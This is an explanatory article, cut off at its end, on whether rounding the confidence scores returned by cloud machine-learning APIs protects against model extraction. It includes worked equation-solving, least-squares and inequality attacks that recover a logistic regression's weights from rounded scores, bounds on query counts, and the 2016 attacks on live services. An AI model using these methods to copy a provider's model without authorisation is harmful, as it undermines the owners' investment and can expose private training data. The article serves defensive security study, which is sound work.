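# Rounding the outputs of cloud machine-learning APIs as a defence against model extraction

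## What does a prediction API reveal, and what does it keep secret?

A prediction API lets people send inputs to a machine-learning model on someone else's server and get its outputs back, without receiving the model itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell this kind of access, usually charging per query, and customers don't have to collect data and train their own model. Many of the outputs are numbers, such as the probability that an email is spam. The server may compute that probability to sixteen digits but send back only two.

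Security researchers have recommended rounding as a defence against model extraction, which means building an exact or approximate copy of a hosted model from its answers to queries. The owner keeps the model's parameters secret. These are numbers, called weights and biases, that are set by training and determine what the model computes. But the server uses them to work out every answer, so each digit it sends can reveal a little about them, and sending fewer digits should reveal less.

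### One query, from input to reply

A toy spam filter might use two features of an email: x₁, the number of links in it, and x₂, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the recipient knows the sender. The filter is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, with a weight of 0.8 for x₁, a weight of −1.5 for x₂ and a bias of 0.18. A user submits an email with two links (x₁ = 2) from a somewhat familiar sender (x₂ = 0.5). The server then does the following:

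1. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the bias: z = 0.8 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.18 = 1.03. This unnormalised score is the logit.
2. It squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.7369159 to seven digits. This is the confidence score, the probability that the classifier reports for the class "spam".
3. It rounds the score to two decimals and sends 0.74, perhaps with the label "spam" attached.

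The user now has the two feature values they chose and the rounded score, 0.74. The weights, the bias, the logit and the remaining digits of the score stay on the server.

The user can work out some of what the API doesn't return. Inverting the logistic function gives the logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a user who receives a score of 0.7369159 can compute a logit of 1.030000. If the API rounds the score to 0.74, the user learns only that it was between 0.735 and 0.745, which puts the logit between about 1.02 and 1.07.

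A classifier with more than two classes has one logit, zᵢ, per class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Language models do the same with tokens (words and fragments of words) as the classes, and their APIs often report the logarithm of the probability (a log-probability, or logprob). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. So even a user with exact, unrounded probabilities can compute only the differences between logits, not the logits themselves.

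### How many digits there are to hide

Internal precision is the number of digits or bits the service uses to compute an output, and returned precision is how many the user receives. The rounding step, δ, is the gap between neighbouring values the API can return. When the API rounds to two decimals, δ is 0.01.

Internal precision depends on the number format. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation, with some bits for the leading digits and others for the exponent. Each bit used for the leading digits adds about 0.3 of a decimal digit of precision. The last column of the table gives the number of stored values that a reply of 0.74 could stand for.

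| Format | Bits for digits | Decimal digits | Gap between neighbours near 0.74 | Values that round to 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | about 16 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 90 trillion |
| float32 | 24 | about 7 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | about 168,000 |
| float16 | 11 | about 3 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2 to 3 | 0.004 | 2 |

Google designed the last of these formats, bfloat16, for neural networks. As Higham (2020) explains in *what is bfloat16 arithmetic*, it keeps the exponent of float32 but cuts the precision from 24 bits to 8, so it can represent only about 65,000 numbers. A provider that computed its final probability in bfloat16 and then rounded it to two decimals would withhold only one bit in the example above. Real systems often mix formats, for example by multiplying in bfloat16 and summing in float32, so the format of the weights doesn't reliably indicate how many digits the final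 score has.

Gaps between floating-point numbers grow with the size of the number. Higham gives 65280, 65536 and 66048 as three consecutive bfloat16 values. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places leaves the same gap everywhere, so it matters whether a service rounds to decimal places or to significant digits. A score of 0.0040 becomes 0.00 at two decimal places, and the user can conclude only that the logit was below about −5.3. At two significant digits, the score stays 0.0040. Rounding log-probabilities is more like rounding to significant digits, because a step of 0.01 in the logarithm changes the probability by about 1%, however likely the token is.

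### Rounding, truncation and smaller weights

Some services may truncate instead, dropping the extra digits so that 0.7369159 becomes 0.73. Truncation distorts scores more than rounding does on average, but the extra error is predictable. If the true values are spread evenly across each step, truncation makes the reply too low by δ/2 on average, while rounding to the nearest value has an average error of zero. The variance of the error is δ²/12 in both cases, as MathWorks' *Compute Quantization Error* shows by simulation and formula. A user who knows that the service truncates can therefore add 0.005 to every score and be no worse off than with rounding. Truncation is not hard to spot either, because the spam filter's two scores will nearly always add up to 0.99, as 0.73 for spam and 0.26 for not-spam do.

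Rounding the outputs is also different from rounding the weights, or quantising the model, which engineers do to save memory and time. Suppose the owner of the spam filter stores its parameters to one decimal place, so that the bias of 0.18 becomes 0.2. The logit for the same email is now 1.05 and the score is 0.7407749. The API now serves a slightly different model, but it can still report seven digits of every score, and an attacker can use those scores to copy the quantised model.

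### What it means to copy a model

Model extraction uses only the query interface. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes it from theft of the file containing the model's weights. Rounding does not protect against that kind of theft. Extraction attackers can also have quite different goals. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classified these goals, and much of the later literature has kept its classification.

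The least demanding goal is task accuracy. The attacker wants a copy that gives the right answer as often as possible, whether or not it reproduces the original's mistakes. They usually train a new model, called a substitute model, on the answers the API returns.

Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the target, including where the target is wrong. It can differ from accuracy, which is how often the copy is right. If a spam filter is right on 90% of emails, a copy that is right on all of them has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. Fidelity matters most to someone who wants to study the target through the copy, for example to find inputs that fool both.

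The most demanding goal is to recover the parameters, which for the spam filter are 0.8, −1.5 and 0.18. For most neural networks, no set of queries can determine the parameters exactly. In a ReLU network, for example, each unit outputs max(0, z), so doubling all the weights and the bias going into one unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore define the achievable version as functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input. In practice, researchers accept a match within a stated error on all or nearly all inputs.

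Rounding probably affects these goals to different degrees. A substitute model that trains on 0.74 instead of 0.7369159 has a target that is off by 0.003, which probably doesn't hurt its accuracy much. Fidelity is likely to suffer more, because copy and target tend to disagree on close calls, where a small error in the score can change the label. Parameter recovery looks the most fragile, since it often relies on tiny differences between outputs. For example, raising the sender score x₂ by 0.001 lowers the spam probability by about 0.0003. That change is visible with seven decimals, but with two the API still returns 0.74. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that an attacker trying to recover a network's weights could read its logits as 64-bit numbers.

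### Why owners want secrecy

Providers have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) noted that a customer with a good copy can stop paying for queries, which undermines any provider that recoups its training costs through those fees. These costs can be very large. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 30.84 million GPU hours for training Meta's language model Llama 3 405B. Meta published the weights, so nobody needs to extract that model, but the figure gives an idea of the sums involved. *Caliber* also cites a report by Anthropic of coordinated campaigns to reproduce the capabilities of its Claude models, with more than 16 million API interactions from about 24,000 accounts.

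Tramèr and colleagues give two further reasons to keep a model secret that have less to do with money. First, a model's parameters can contain traces of private training data, such as medical records, and attacks that extract those traces often work better when the attacker has the whole model. Second, some models are used to detect misuse, and a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test drafts offline until one gets through.

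### Who the attacker is

How well a defence works depends on the attacker, and studies of output rounding usually assume the attacker is a paying customer. Wang and colleagues assume one who has a standard subscription, may submit any input, and knows what task the model performs but not its architecture, parameters or training data. Other studies give the attacker more information, and knowing the architecture in particular can change what is possible. The customer sees only the API's replies. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks that measure response times or a chip's power consumption, which do not rely on the numbers in the reply.

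It is safest to assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes method to suit it. Anyone who sees a few dozen scores that all stop at the second decimal can easily work out δ.

The attacker's main constraint is the query budget, the number of queries that fees and rate limits allow. Fees alone may not be much of a barrier. At the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues found at Google in 2016, $0.50 per thousand queries, a million queries cost $500. Published budgets may also greatly understate what an attack needed, so *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a set of guidelines for research on these attacks, recommends that researchers count every query and state what data the attacker started with.

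The last part of the threat model is what each reply contains. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of access: the top label only, the top label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Rounding is a separate control because it limits the digits in each number, not how many numbers are returned. Rounding a two-class score to a whole number, however, leaves only the label, which is label-only access (cryptographers call it the hard-label setting). A label from a two-class model carries at most one bit, while a score with two decimals can take 101 values and so carries at most 6.7 bits.

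An attacker cannot calculate 0.7369159 from a single reply of 0.74, because many other scores round to the same value. Sending the same email again does not help, as the reply will be 0.74 every time. But the attacker can send thousands of different emails, and the same three parameters determine every answer. Information that an API leaves out of its replies may not always stay secret. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered language models' hidden logits, including their common level, from interfaces that returned only the chosen token. The question for rounding is whether it removes the withheld digits or only makes them harder to obtain.

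## Why do cloud services round their outputs, and what does rounding cost users?

A provider might round a score for at least five reasons. Short numbers are easier to read, and they make replies smaller. The later digits may have no statistical meaning, or the hardware may not have computed them accurately. Rounding may also make the model harder to attack. This security reason is documented in research papers and published guidance, while the other four are ordinary engineering choices that a provider has little reason to explain. If an API returns two decimals and the provider hasn't said why, the rounding isn't necessarily a defence.

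### Everyday reasons to round

Readability is the simplest. On a dashboard, "spam: 74%" is as useful to a person as "spam: 73.69159%", and quicker to take in.

Rounding makes replies smaller, but it saves little data when a classifier has few classes. Most web APIs reply in JSON, a text format in which a score with sixteen decimals takes up 18 characters and 0.74 takes up four. For the two-class spam filter, rounding both scores saves 28 bytes per reply, which is probably less than the size of the reply's headers. For a classifier that returned scores for 1,000 classes, rounding would save about 14 kilobytes per reply, before compression.

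The statistical reason is stronger. Suppose a user collects emails that all score 0.7369159 and wants to check whether 73.7% of them are spam rather than 74%. The spam share in a sample of n emails has a standard error of about 0.44/√n, so the user would need about 80,000 such emails to tell the two apart at two standard errors, and about 78 trillion to check the seventh decimal.

Some digits are also just artefacts of the number format, so a long number in a reply is poor evidence of an accurate computation. If a server computes the spam score in float32 and then converts it to float64 for printing, the reply can read 0.7369158864021301. The exact value begins 0.7369158958, so the first seven decimals are right and the other nine come from the conversion. In bfloat16 the same score would print as 0.73828125, which is wrong from the third decimal on.

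The security case for rounding is that it appears to hinder attackers while doing little harm to honest users. The third to seventh digits of a spam filter's reported probability are almost useless to someone who wants to know whether an email is spam, but they greatly help an attacker recover the filter's weights because they determine the logit far more precisely.

### The 2015 proposal

The security advice to round outputs goes back at least to 2015, when Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart's *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* tested rounding against model inversion. Unlike model extraction, model inversion aims to reconstruct training data. In the paper's main example, an attacker who knows a person's name tries to reconstruct a picture of their face by querying a face-recognition model that returns a confidence score for each name.

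The attack searches for the image that the model most confidently matches to the name. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, checks whether the score goes up or down, and does the same for every other pixel. The attacker then uses these results to alter the whole image in a way that raises the score, and repeats the process from the new image. The photographs in the experiment had 10,304 pixels, so at about two queries per pixel, each round takes more than 20,000 queries.

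With unrounded scores, the attack worked well on the simplest of the three models, a softmax classifier trained on photographs of 40 people. When the attack had direct access to that model, paid online workers matched the reconstructed face to the right photograph up to 87% of the time. The version that could only query the model was slower but produced images that looked identical.

Rounding interferes with the pixel-by-pixel measurements because a slight change to one pixel usually moves the score by much less than the rounding step. The API then returns the same number as before, and the attacker can't tell which direction is better. Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the softmax model's scores to steps from 0.001 to 0.1 and ran the attack again. At a step of 0.05 the image was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image at all.

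This experiment is weak support for general advice. It covered one model and one attack, and the evidence is a row of reconstructed faces. The researchers didn't repeat the line-up test they had used for the main attack. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 is also five times coarser than rounding to two decimals and leaves only 21 possible scores. The researchers concluded that rounded scores stay useful for many purposes, but they didn't measure what users lose. They acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether an attacker could adapt, for example by making larger changes to the pixels.

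An attacker can also copy the model first and then invert the copy offline. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues found that doing this to a face-recognition model took about 41,000 queries for all 40 faces, compared with about 800,000 for attacking the API face by face. So rounding that stops inversion through the API may not protect the faces if it still lets an attacker copy the model.

### What services returned in 2016

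Fredrikson and colleagues noted that face-recognition APIs at the time commonly returned floating-point confidence scores along with the person's name. Tramèr and colleagues looked at five general machine-learning services. Four of them, run by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, returned high-precision confidence scores, while the fifth, PredictionIO, returned only labels.

Amazon gave 16 significant digits, about as many as float64 can hold. BigML, a company that mainly hosted decision trees, rounded to five decimal places. That would still narrow the spam filter's logit to a range about 0.00005 wide, a thousand times narrower than two decimal places allow. BigML may have chosen five for tidiness or for security. These figures are ten years old, and providers change their reply formats, so they are not a reliable guide to what customers receive today.

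Some systems have also exposed scores that users didn't need to see. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case involving an email-security product from Proofpoint. Researchers noticed that the product left its model's scores in the headers of the emails it processed, so they sent many emails through it and collected the scores. MITRE's separate entry for this kind of attack, *Discover AI Model Outputs*, covers scores that the system doesn't need to expose and that end users were never supposed to use. The provider can simply remove such scores, which protects the model better than rounding them and doesn't affect honest users.

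### How rounding became standard advice

The clearest recommendation comes from Microsoft's guidance for engineers who review the security of machine-learning products, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). Under "Model Stealing", it advises returning rounded confidence values because "Most legitimate callers do not need multiple decimal places of precision." It doesn't specify how many decimal places to keep.

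The 2019 document also cites no source for its advice to round outputs as a defence against model stealing. Its bibliography includes the 2015 paper, but that paper tested rounding against model inversion. The document does cite Tramèr and colleagues for the more general advice to return less detail. A newer Microsoft page on threat modelling for AI still lists the 2019 document as a resource.

This guidance also comes closest, among the sources here, to a provider stating a security motive. Marshall and colleagues say the measures in their document are used to protect Microsoft's products and services. But they don't name any service that rounds its scores, so the document is not evidence that a particular Microsoft API returns two decimals for security reasons.

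MITRE has made its advice more specific. An older copy of the ATLAS entry, kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has a single sentence about decreasing the "fidelity" of outputs. The July 2026 version covers only predictive AI, such as classifiers. MITRE now advises providers to return only what the application requires, which may mean withholding confidence scores and logits or reducing their precision. The entry lists no references.

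The most careful version of this advice is in *Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP suggests rounding scores, replacing them with coarse ranges or removing them. It cites no experiment either, but it warns that attackers may still estimate a hidden score by submitting many similar inputs and watching for changes in the output, and that some attacks need only labels. OWASP therefore tells providers to test how much risk the measure removes rather than assume that it works.

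Some compliance checks also cover rounding. HITRUST, an organisation whose framework companies use for security assessments, requires them to reduce the precision of AI outputs in some cases, such as when a company trained its model on confidential data. It gives rounded confidence scores as an example. Assessors look for a policy and for evidence that the company follows it. But HITRUST sets no maximum number of digits, so a service that went from sixteen decimals to six could argue that it complies, even though BigML returned fewer than six in 2016.

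HITRUST supports the requirement by citing other guidance, including OWASP's and MITRE's. The documents partly rely on one another, so their number is weak evidence of how well rounding works. Research was also available in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, in which Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing. They found that output perturbation (altering replies before sending them) was one of the two most prominent kinds of defence. They also warned that attackers can get around many of the published defences, and that others work only under specific conditions.

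The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not recommend rounding. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) gives three examples of measures against extraction: limiting queries, detecting suspicious ones, and designing systems that leak less through side channels such as electromagnetic emissions. These are only examples, so leaving out rounding does not mean NIST rejects it. But NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around even the measures it lists. It adds that differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what outputs reveal about any one training record, does not protect the model itself.

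### What honest users lose

Microsoft's claim that most callers don't need several decimals is plausible for users who only want the most likely class. Rounding can make two scores equal, but it never moves a lower score above a higher one. In the spam filter, the two scores tie only if both round to 0.50, which happens when the spam probability is between 0.495 and 0.505. Even then, the user still gets the same label if the server chooses it from the unrounded scores and returns it with the rounded ones.

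Classifiers with very many classes are an exception. The top score among K classes is at least 1/K, so with 200 classes or fewer it can't fall below 0.005. With 1,000 classes, the top score might be only 0.004, and a user who receives only scores rounded to two decimals would see all zeros.

Rounding affects rankings more than labels. A bank that scores 10,000 payments a day and receives scores rounded to two decimals gets at most 101 different values, so some value must be shared by at least 100 payments. Suppose 400 payments score above 0.995 and the bank's staff have time to check 50. All 400 come back as 1.00, so the staff have to choose among them at random or by some other criterion.

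Rounding does the most damage when the predicted event is rare, because then small probabilities matter. Suppose a bank spends $10 to review a payment and loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent. A $5,000 payment is then worth reviewing when its fraud probability is above 0.002.

| Fraud score | Score at two decimals | Expected loss from the full score | Expected loss from the rounded score |
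|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | $0.50 | $0 |
| 0.004 | 0.00 | $20 | $0 |
| 0.006 | 0.01 | $30 | $50 |
| 0.214 | 0.21 | $1,070 | $1,050 |

The bank should review the payment that scores 0.004 but won't, because after rounding it can't distinguish that payment from one that is 40 times less likely to be fraudulent. In the last row, the same rounding changes the expected loss by only 2% and doesn't affect the decision.

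Rounding scores near 1 causes similar trouble when users have to correct them. Developers often train fraud models on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, even if only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The user then has to multiply the odds, p/(1 − p) for a score p, by about 0.001. A score of 0.996 becomes a fraud probability of about 20%, while 0.9996 becomes about 71%. At two decimals both scores round to 1.00, which gives infinite odds, so the user can't correct them.

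Rounding can also damage calibration. A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of, say, 20% happen 20% of the time. If a calibrated model gives 10,000 payments scores that are all below 0.005 and average 0.002, about 20 of those payments should be fraudulent. Rounded to two decimal places, the scores all become 0.00, which implies no frauds. Some standard measures of forecast quality then become unusable. Log loss, for example, adds −ln(p) for each event that occurs, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a single fraud with a score of 0.00 makes the total infinite.

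Rounding hardly changes calibration in the middle of the range. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Rounding calibrated forecasts to two decimals adds about 0.000008 to the Brier score on average, while a calibrated forecast of 74% has a Brier score of about 0.19 even without rounding.

For users who combine several models, the effect of rounding also depends on the method. Averaging is safe because if each score is off by at most 0.005, the average is too, but multiplying odds can fail. Suppose two fraud models, both trained on balanced data, rely on independent evidence and return 0.004 and 0.999. Multiplying their odds gives about 4 to 1, a fraud probability of 80%. If the scores are rounded to 0.00 and 1.00, the product of the odds is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

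Microsoft's claim holds for many customers but not for those who deal with rare events or use the scores in further calculations. OWASP makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where people need to know how confident the model is. Even then, it recommends giving them no more precision than the task requires.

A provider could reduce these drawbacks by rounding the logit instead of the probability. With a logit step of 0.05, the precision at a score of 0.74 would be about the same as with two decimals, but 0.004 and 0.0001 would remain distinct, as would 0.996 and 0.9996. But attackers would receive the same extra information. When probabilities are rounded to two decimals, an email with a score of 0.0001 gives them little more than an upper limit on the logit. Rounding the logit instead would give them its value to within 0.025.

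## How well does rounding protect simple models?

Rounding gives a logistic regression little protection, because every rounded score still narrows down the same few parameters and the attacker can keep requesting more scores. It protects some decision trees better, because the attacker needs to tell their scores apart and rounding can make different scores identical.

### Solving for the parameters

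A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, one weight per feature plus the bias. It computes p = σ(w·x + β), where x is the list of features, w the list of weights, β the bias and σ the logistic function. As before, inverting σ gives the logit:

w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The attacker chose x and can compute the right-hand side from the returned score, so only w and β are unknown. The equation is linear in them, so d + 1 queries determine all d + 1 unknowns, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

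The spam filter from the earlier sections has three unknowns, so three emails are enough:

| Links (x₁) | Sender score (x₂) | Returned score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5448789 | β = 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7271082 | w₁ + β = 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2108183 | w₂ + β = −1.32 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −1.5. Tramèr and colleagues call this an equation-solving attack, and point out that the attacker can send all the queries in one batch, since none depends on an earlier reply. The size of the training set doesn't affect the number of queries needed, so a model trained on ten million emails takes as many to copy as one trained on a thousand, if both use the same features.

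### What rounding does to the equations

If the API rounds to two decimals, the same three emails return 0.54, 0.73 and 0.21. Solving the equations now gives w₁ = 0.83, w₂ = −1.49 and β = 0.16. The parameters are slightly off, but the copy is still good. It labels emails differently from the original only if they have no links and a sender score between 0.108 and 0.12, or one link and a sender score between 0.653 and 0.670.

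The error that rounding causes in the logit depends on the score, p. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so a small error in the score becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the logit. Rounding to the nearest multiple of δ moves a score by at most δ/2, which changes the logit by up to about (δ/2)/(p(1 − p)). At two decimals, that is 0.02 for a score of 0.5, and it grows quickly as the score approaches 0 or 1.

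| Returned score | Possible logits at two decimals | Width of the range | Width at five decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| 0.74 | 1.02 to 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0.90 | 2.14 to 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 4.18 to 5.29 | 1.11 | 0.001 |
| 1.00 | above 5.29 | unlimited | unlimited |

Rounding hides the most information when the model is very sure of its answer. An attacker who can submit any input will choose ones that score in the middle. An attacker who has only real emails, most of them obviously spam or obviously harmless, has fewer of these to choose from.

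Solving the equations can magnify these errors. Suppose the attacker sends two emails with two links each and sender scores of 0.50 and 0.55. The API returns 0.74 and 0.72, which correspond to logits of 1.046 and 0.944. To get w₂, the attacker divides the difference in logits, −0.102, by the difference in sender scores, 0.05, and gets −2.03 instead of −1.5. If the sender scores are only 0.005 apart, the API returns 0.74 for both emails and the estimate of w₂ is zero.

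Spacing the queries further apart helps, but only up to a point. The model returns 0.98 for an email with five links and a sender score of 0. Comparing this with the email that has no links gives w₁ = 0.75. This is a worse estimate than the 0.83 from the one-link email, because rounding reduces accuracy more at 0.98 than at the one-link email's 0.73.

In a bigger system, the attacker puts the queries into a matrix A, with one row per query, and multiplies the logits by the inverse of A. This also multiplies the rounding errors by the inverse. *Memoryless scalar quantization for random frames* (Melnykova and Yılmaz, 2018) gives a formula for rounded linear measurements, which here would be the logits. If the rounding errors behave like independent random noise, the expected total squared error in the unknowns is δ²/12 times the sum of the squared entries of the inverse. For rounded probabilities,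 δ/(p(1 − p)) approximately replaces δ.

The inverse has very large entries when some queries are nearly redundant, like the two emails with similar sender scores. If an attacker picks features at random from a normal distribution and sends exactly as many queries as there are unknowns, the average squared error is infinite, because a few sets of queries happen to be nearly redundant and produce enormous errors.

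### More queries, smaller errors

An attacker can compensate for rounding by sending more queries than there are unknown parameters. Because of rounding errors, no set of parameters will fit all the computed logits exactly, so the attacker uses least squares to find the set that minimises the sum of the squared differences.

For the spam filter, twelve emails will do, combining zero to three links with sender scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The API still returns only two decimals:

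| | True value | From 3 rounded scores | From 12 rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.8 | 0.834 | 0.805 |
| w₂ | −1.5 | −1.485 | −1.508 |
| β | 0.18 | 0.160 | 0.180 |

The estimate of the bias is more accurate here than an attacker could usually expect, but the general improvement isn't due to chance. The twelve-email copy gives the email from the first section a score of 0.738, compared with 0.737 from the original. If sender scores are spread evenly, the two filters disagree on fewer than one email in 1,000.

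The same approach works on larger models. One example is a model with 41 unknown parameters, random normal features with a standard deviation of 1, and scores near 0.5 that the API rounds to two decimals. With 82 queries, twice the minimum, the typical error in each parameter is about 0.002. It would be roughly three times larger if the scores were around 0.9.

Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, who needs new emails whose unrounded outputs fall at different points within the rounding step. Wang and colleagues prove that repetition also doesn't help against a related defence that adds noise determined by the input.

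Melnykova and Yılmaz found that the error in a least-squares estimate of the model's parameters falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries per unknown, so four times as many queries halve it. But they also proved that the error doesn't always fall to zero, because rounding errors aren't truly random. For example, if every feature can only be +1 or −1, a model with ten features has just 1,024 possible inputs, and an attacker who has tried them all can learn nothing more from further queries. That attacker has little need for the parameters, though, having already collected all the API's answers. For normally distributed queries, the leftover error is far too small to matter, around 10⁻³⁴ in one of their examples.

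Least squares also wastes information. A reply of 0.74 means that the logit is between 1.02 and 1.07, but least squares treats it as a noisy measurement. The solution may even be a model that would have returned different numbers for some of the queries.

An attacker can treat each rounded score as two inequalities and look for parameters that satisfy all of them. For logistic regression, a score of 0.74, rounded to two decimal places, means that 1.02 ≤ w·x + β ≤ 1.07. Finding the parameters is then a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. Even a score of 1.00 helps, since it means that the logit, w·x + β, is above 5.29.

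Jacques (2014) analysed this approach in *Error Decay of (almost) Consistent Signal Estimations from Quantized Gaussian Random Projections*. With N unknowns and M queries, its worst-case error shrinks about as fast as N/M, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the error of least squares shrinks as N·δ/√M. Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 100,000 would therefore cut the error tenfold with least squares, but nearly a hundredfold with the inequalities.

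Jacques's theorems assume normally distributed queries and a known random offset added before rounding. Prediction APIs don't add one, so the rates are only a guide. Earlier work he cites shows that no method can beat the N/M rate when the queries are fixed in advance. That limit doesn't cover an attacker who chooses each query based on earlier replies, for instance by searching for the exact inputs where the rounded score changes.

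### The fewest queries that could work

A counting argument does cover such attackers. With 101 possible scores at two decimals, a reply carries at most log₂(101) ≈ 6.66 bits. Suppose the model has 100 parameters and the attacker wants 24 bits of each, the precision of float32. That makes 2,400 bits, and 2,400/6.66 is just over 360, so the attacker needs at least 361 queries.

| Reply | Most bits per reply | Fewest queries for 24 bits per parameter | Fewest queries for 7 bits per parameter |
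|---|---|---|---|
| Score with five decimals | 16.61 | 145 | 43 |
| Score with two decimals | 6.66 | 361 | 106 |
| Label only (two classes) | 1 | 2,400 | 700 |

If an API rounds each reply to two decimals, n replies can form at most 101ⁿ different sequences. If there are more possible models than sequences, at least two models must produce the same one, and the attacker can't tell them apart. This is true however the attacker picks the queries and however much computing power they have.

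This calculation assumes that the replies are the attacker's only source of information and that all 2²⁴⁰⁰ combinations of parameters are possible. An attacker who knows that most of the weights are zero, or who has a similar model to start from, has fewer bits to find. A classifier with more than two classes returns several scores, so each reply can carry more than 6.66 bits.

The bound is a minimum, so an attacker may need more than 361 queries. At 16 decimals the same calculation gives 46 queries, but equation solving needs 100, one for each unknown. Real replies also carry less than the maximum information when some scores are much more common than others. If 45% of replies are 0.00, 45% are 1.00 and the rest are spread evenly in between, a reply carries only about 2 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 1,180 queries.

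This is rather discouraging for a provider. Going from five decimals to two raises the minimum number of queries by a factor of 2.5, which an attacker who pays a fraction of a cent per query would barely notice. Removing the score raises it by another factor of 6.6. There is also no proof that an attacker needs many more queries than the minimum. Wang and colleagues say that a lower bound on the number of queries needed to copy a whole model remains an open problem, even for the added noise in their own defence.

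### The 2016 experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested equation solving on models they had trained themselves, using public and synthetic data, as stand-ins for customers' private models. The datasets included census records, handwritten digits and tumour measurements. They scaled the numeric features to between −1 and 1 and converted each categorical feature into a set of yes/no features.

They then compared the copy's labels with the original's on held-out data and on 10,000 random points. They called the share of matching labels "extraction accuracy", but others call it fidelity, as Oliynyk and colleagues note in their survey.

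With unrounded scores, the attack on two-class logistic regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy matched its target on all tested inputs, and its probabilities differed from the target's by less than 10⁻⁹. The attack also worked on Amazon's live service, where copying a ten-class digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

That digit classifier was a softmax model, which has separate weights and a bias for each class, so it has c(d + 1) parameters for c classes. Under the softmax formula, every score depends on all of them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched numerically for the parameters that best reproduced the returned probabilities, much as one would train such a model, instead of solving linear equations. They needed about one query per parameter, or 260 queries on average.

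In principle, an attacker could use fewer queries, as d + 1 exact replies would be enough. The logarithm of the ratio of two class scores equals the difference between their logits, which gives a linear equation. But this method works poorly with rounded scores, because a score of 0.00 has no logarithm. The numerical search can still use such a score, because it only has to find parameters that make that class unlikely.

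The researchers rounded the class probabilities from these softmax models to five, four, three and two decimal places, and repeated the attack each time. With five or four places, the attack worked as well as without rounding. With three or two, it worked less well, but still far better than an attack that used only labels. The researchers published the average errors as a chart, without exact figures.

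This result is unsurprising given the calculation above. At four decimals, the logit of a score near 0.5 is off by at most 0.0002, so the copy can mislabel only inputs extremely close to the boundary between two classes. BigML's five decimals gave these models no measurable protection. A provider would have had to round to three decimals or fewer to make any difference in this experiment.

For the labels-only comparison, the team used a method they call adaptive retraining. The attacker starts with random queries and trains a model on the returned labels. They then send new queries from the region where that model is least certain, train again with the new labels added, and repeat. The table shows what it cost to replace scores with labels:

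| Target | What the API returns | Average number of queries | Labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | Full scores | 41 | 100% |
| Two-class logistic regression | Labels only | 827 | over 99% |
| Softmax regression | Full scores | 260 | 100% |
| Softmax regression | Labels only | 26,000 | over 99.9% |

An older attack by Lowd and Meek, which finds points on the decision boundary, needed about 2,050 queries for the two-class models. All of these attacks would have cost little. At Google's minimum price at the time, 26,000 queries cost $13.

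By the counting bound, extracting 24 bits of each parameter from a 41-parameter model takes at least 984 one-bit labels, so adaptive retraining can't have recovered the parameters to that precision with 827 queries. It didn't need to, because a much rougher copy can agree with the target on 99% of labels.

The researchers didn't report results for rounded two-class models. They also repeated their existing attack instead of designing one for rounded scores, for example by treating each score as a range or by using more queries to make up for the lost digits. An adaptive attacker would probably do better, so rounding to two or three decimals probably protects models less than the results indicate. On the other hand, the researchers measured only whether the labels matched, and a copy can match the original's labels while its parameters are noticeably off.

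### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each input through a series of questions, such as whether an email has more than three links, until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every email that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score, so the tree has no smooth formula that would give an attacker equations to solve.

Tramèr and colleagues found another use for the scores. If each leaf has a different score, the score reveals which leaf an input reached. The attack then goes as follows:

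1. The attacker sends a random input and records the label and score as the name of a leaf.
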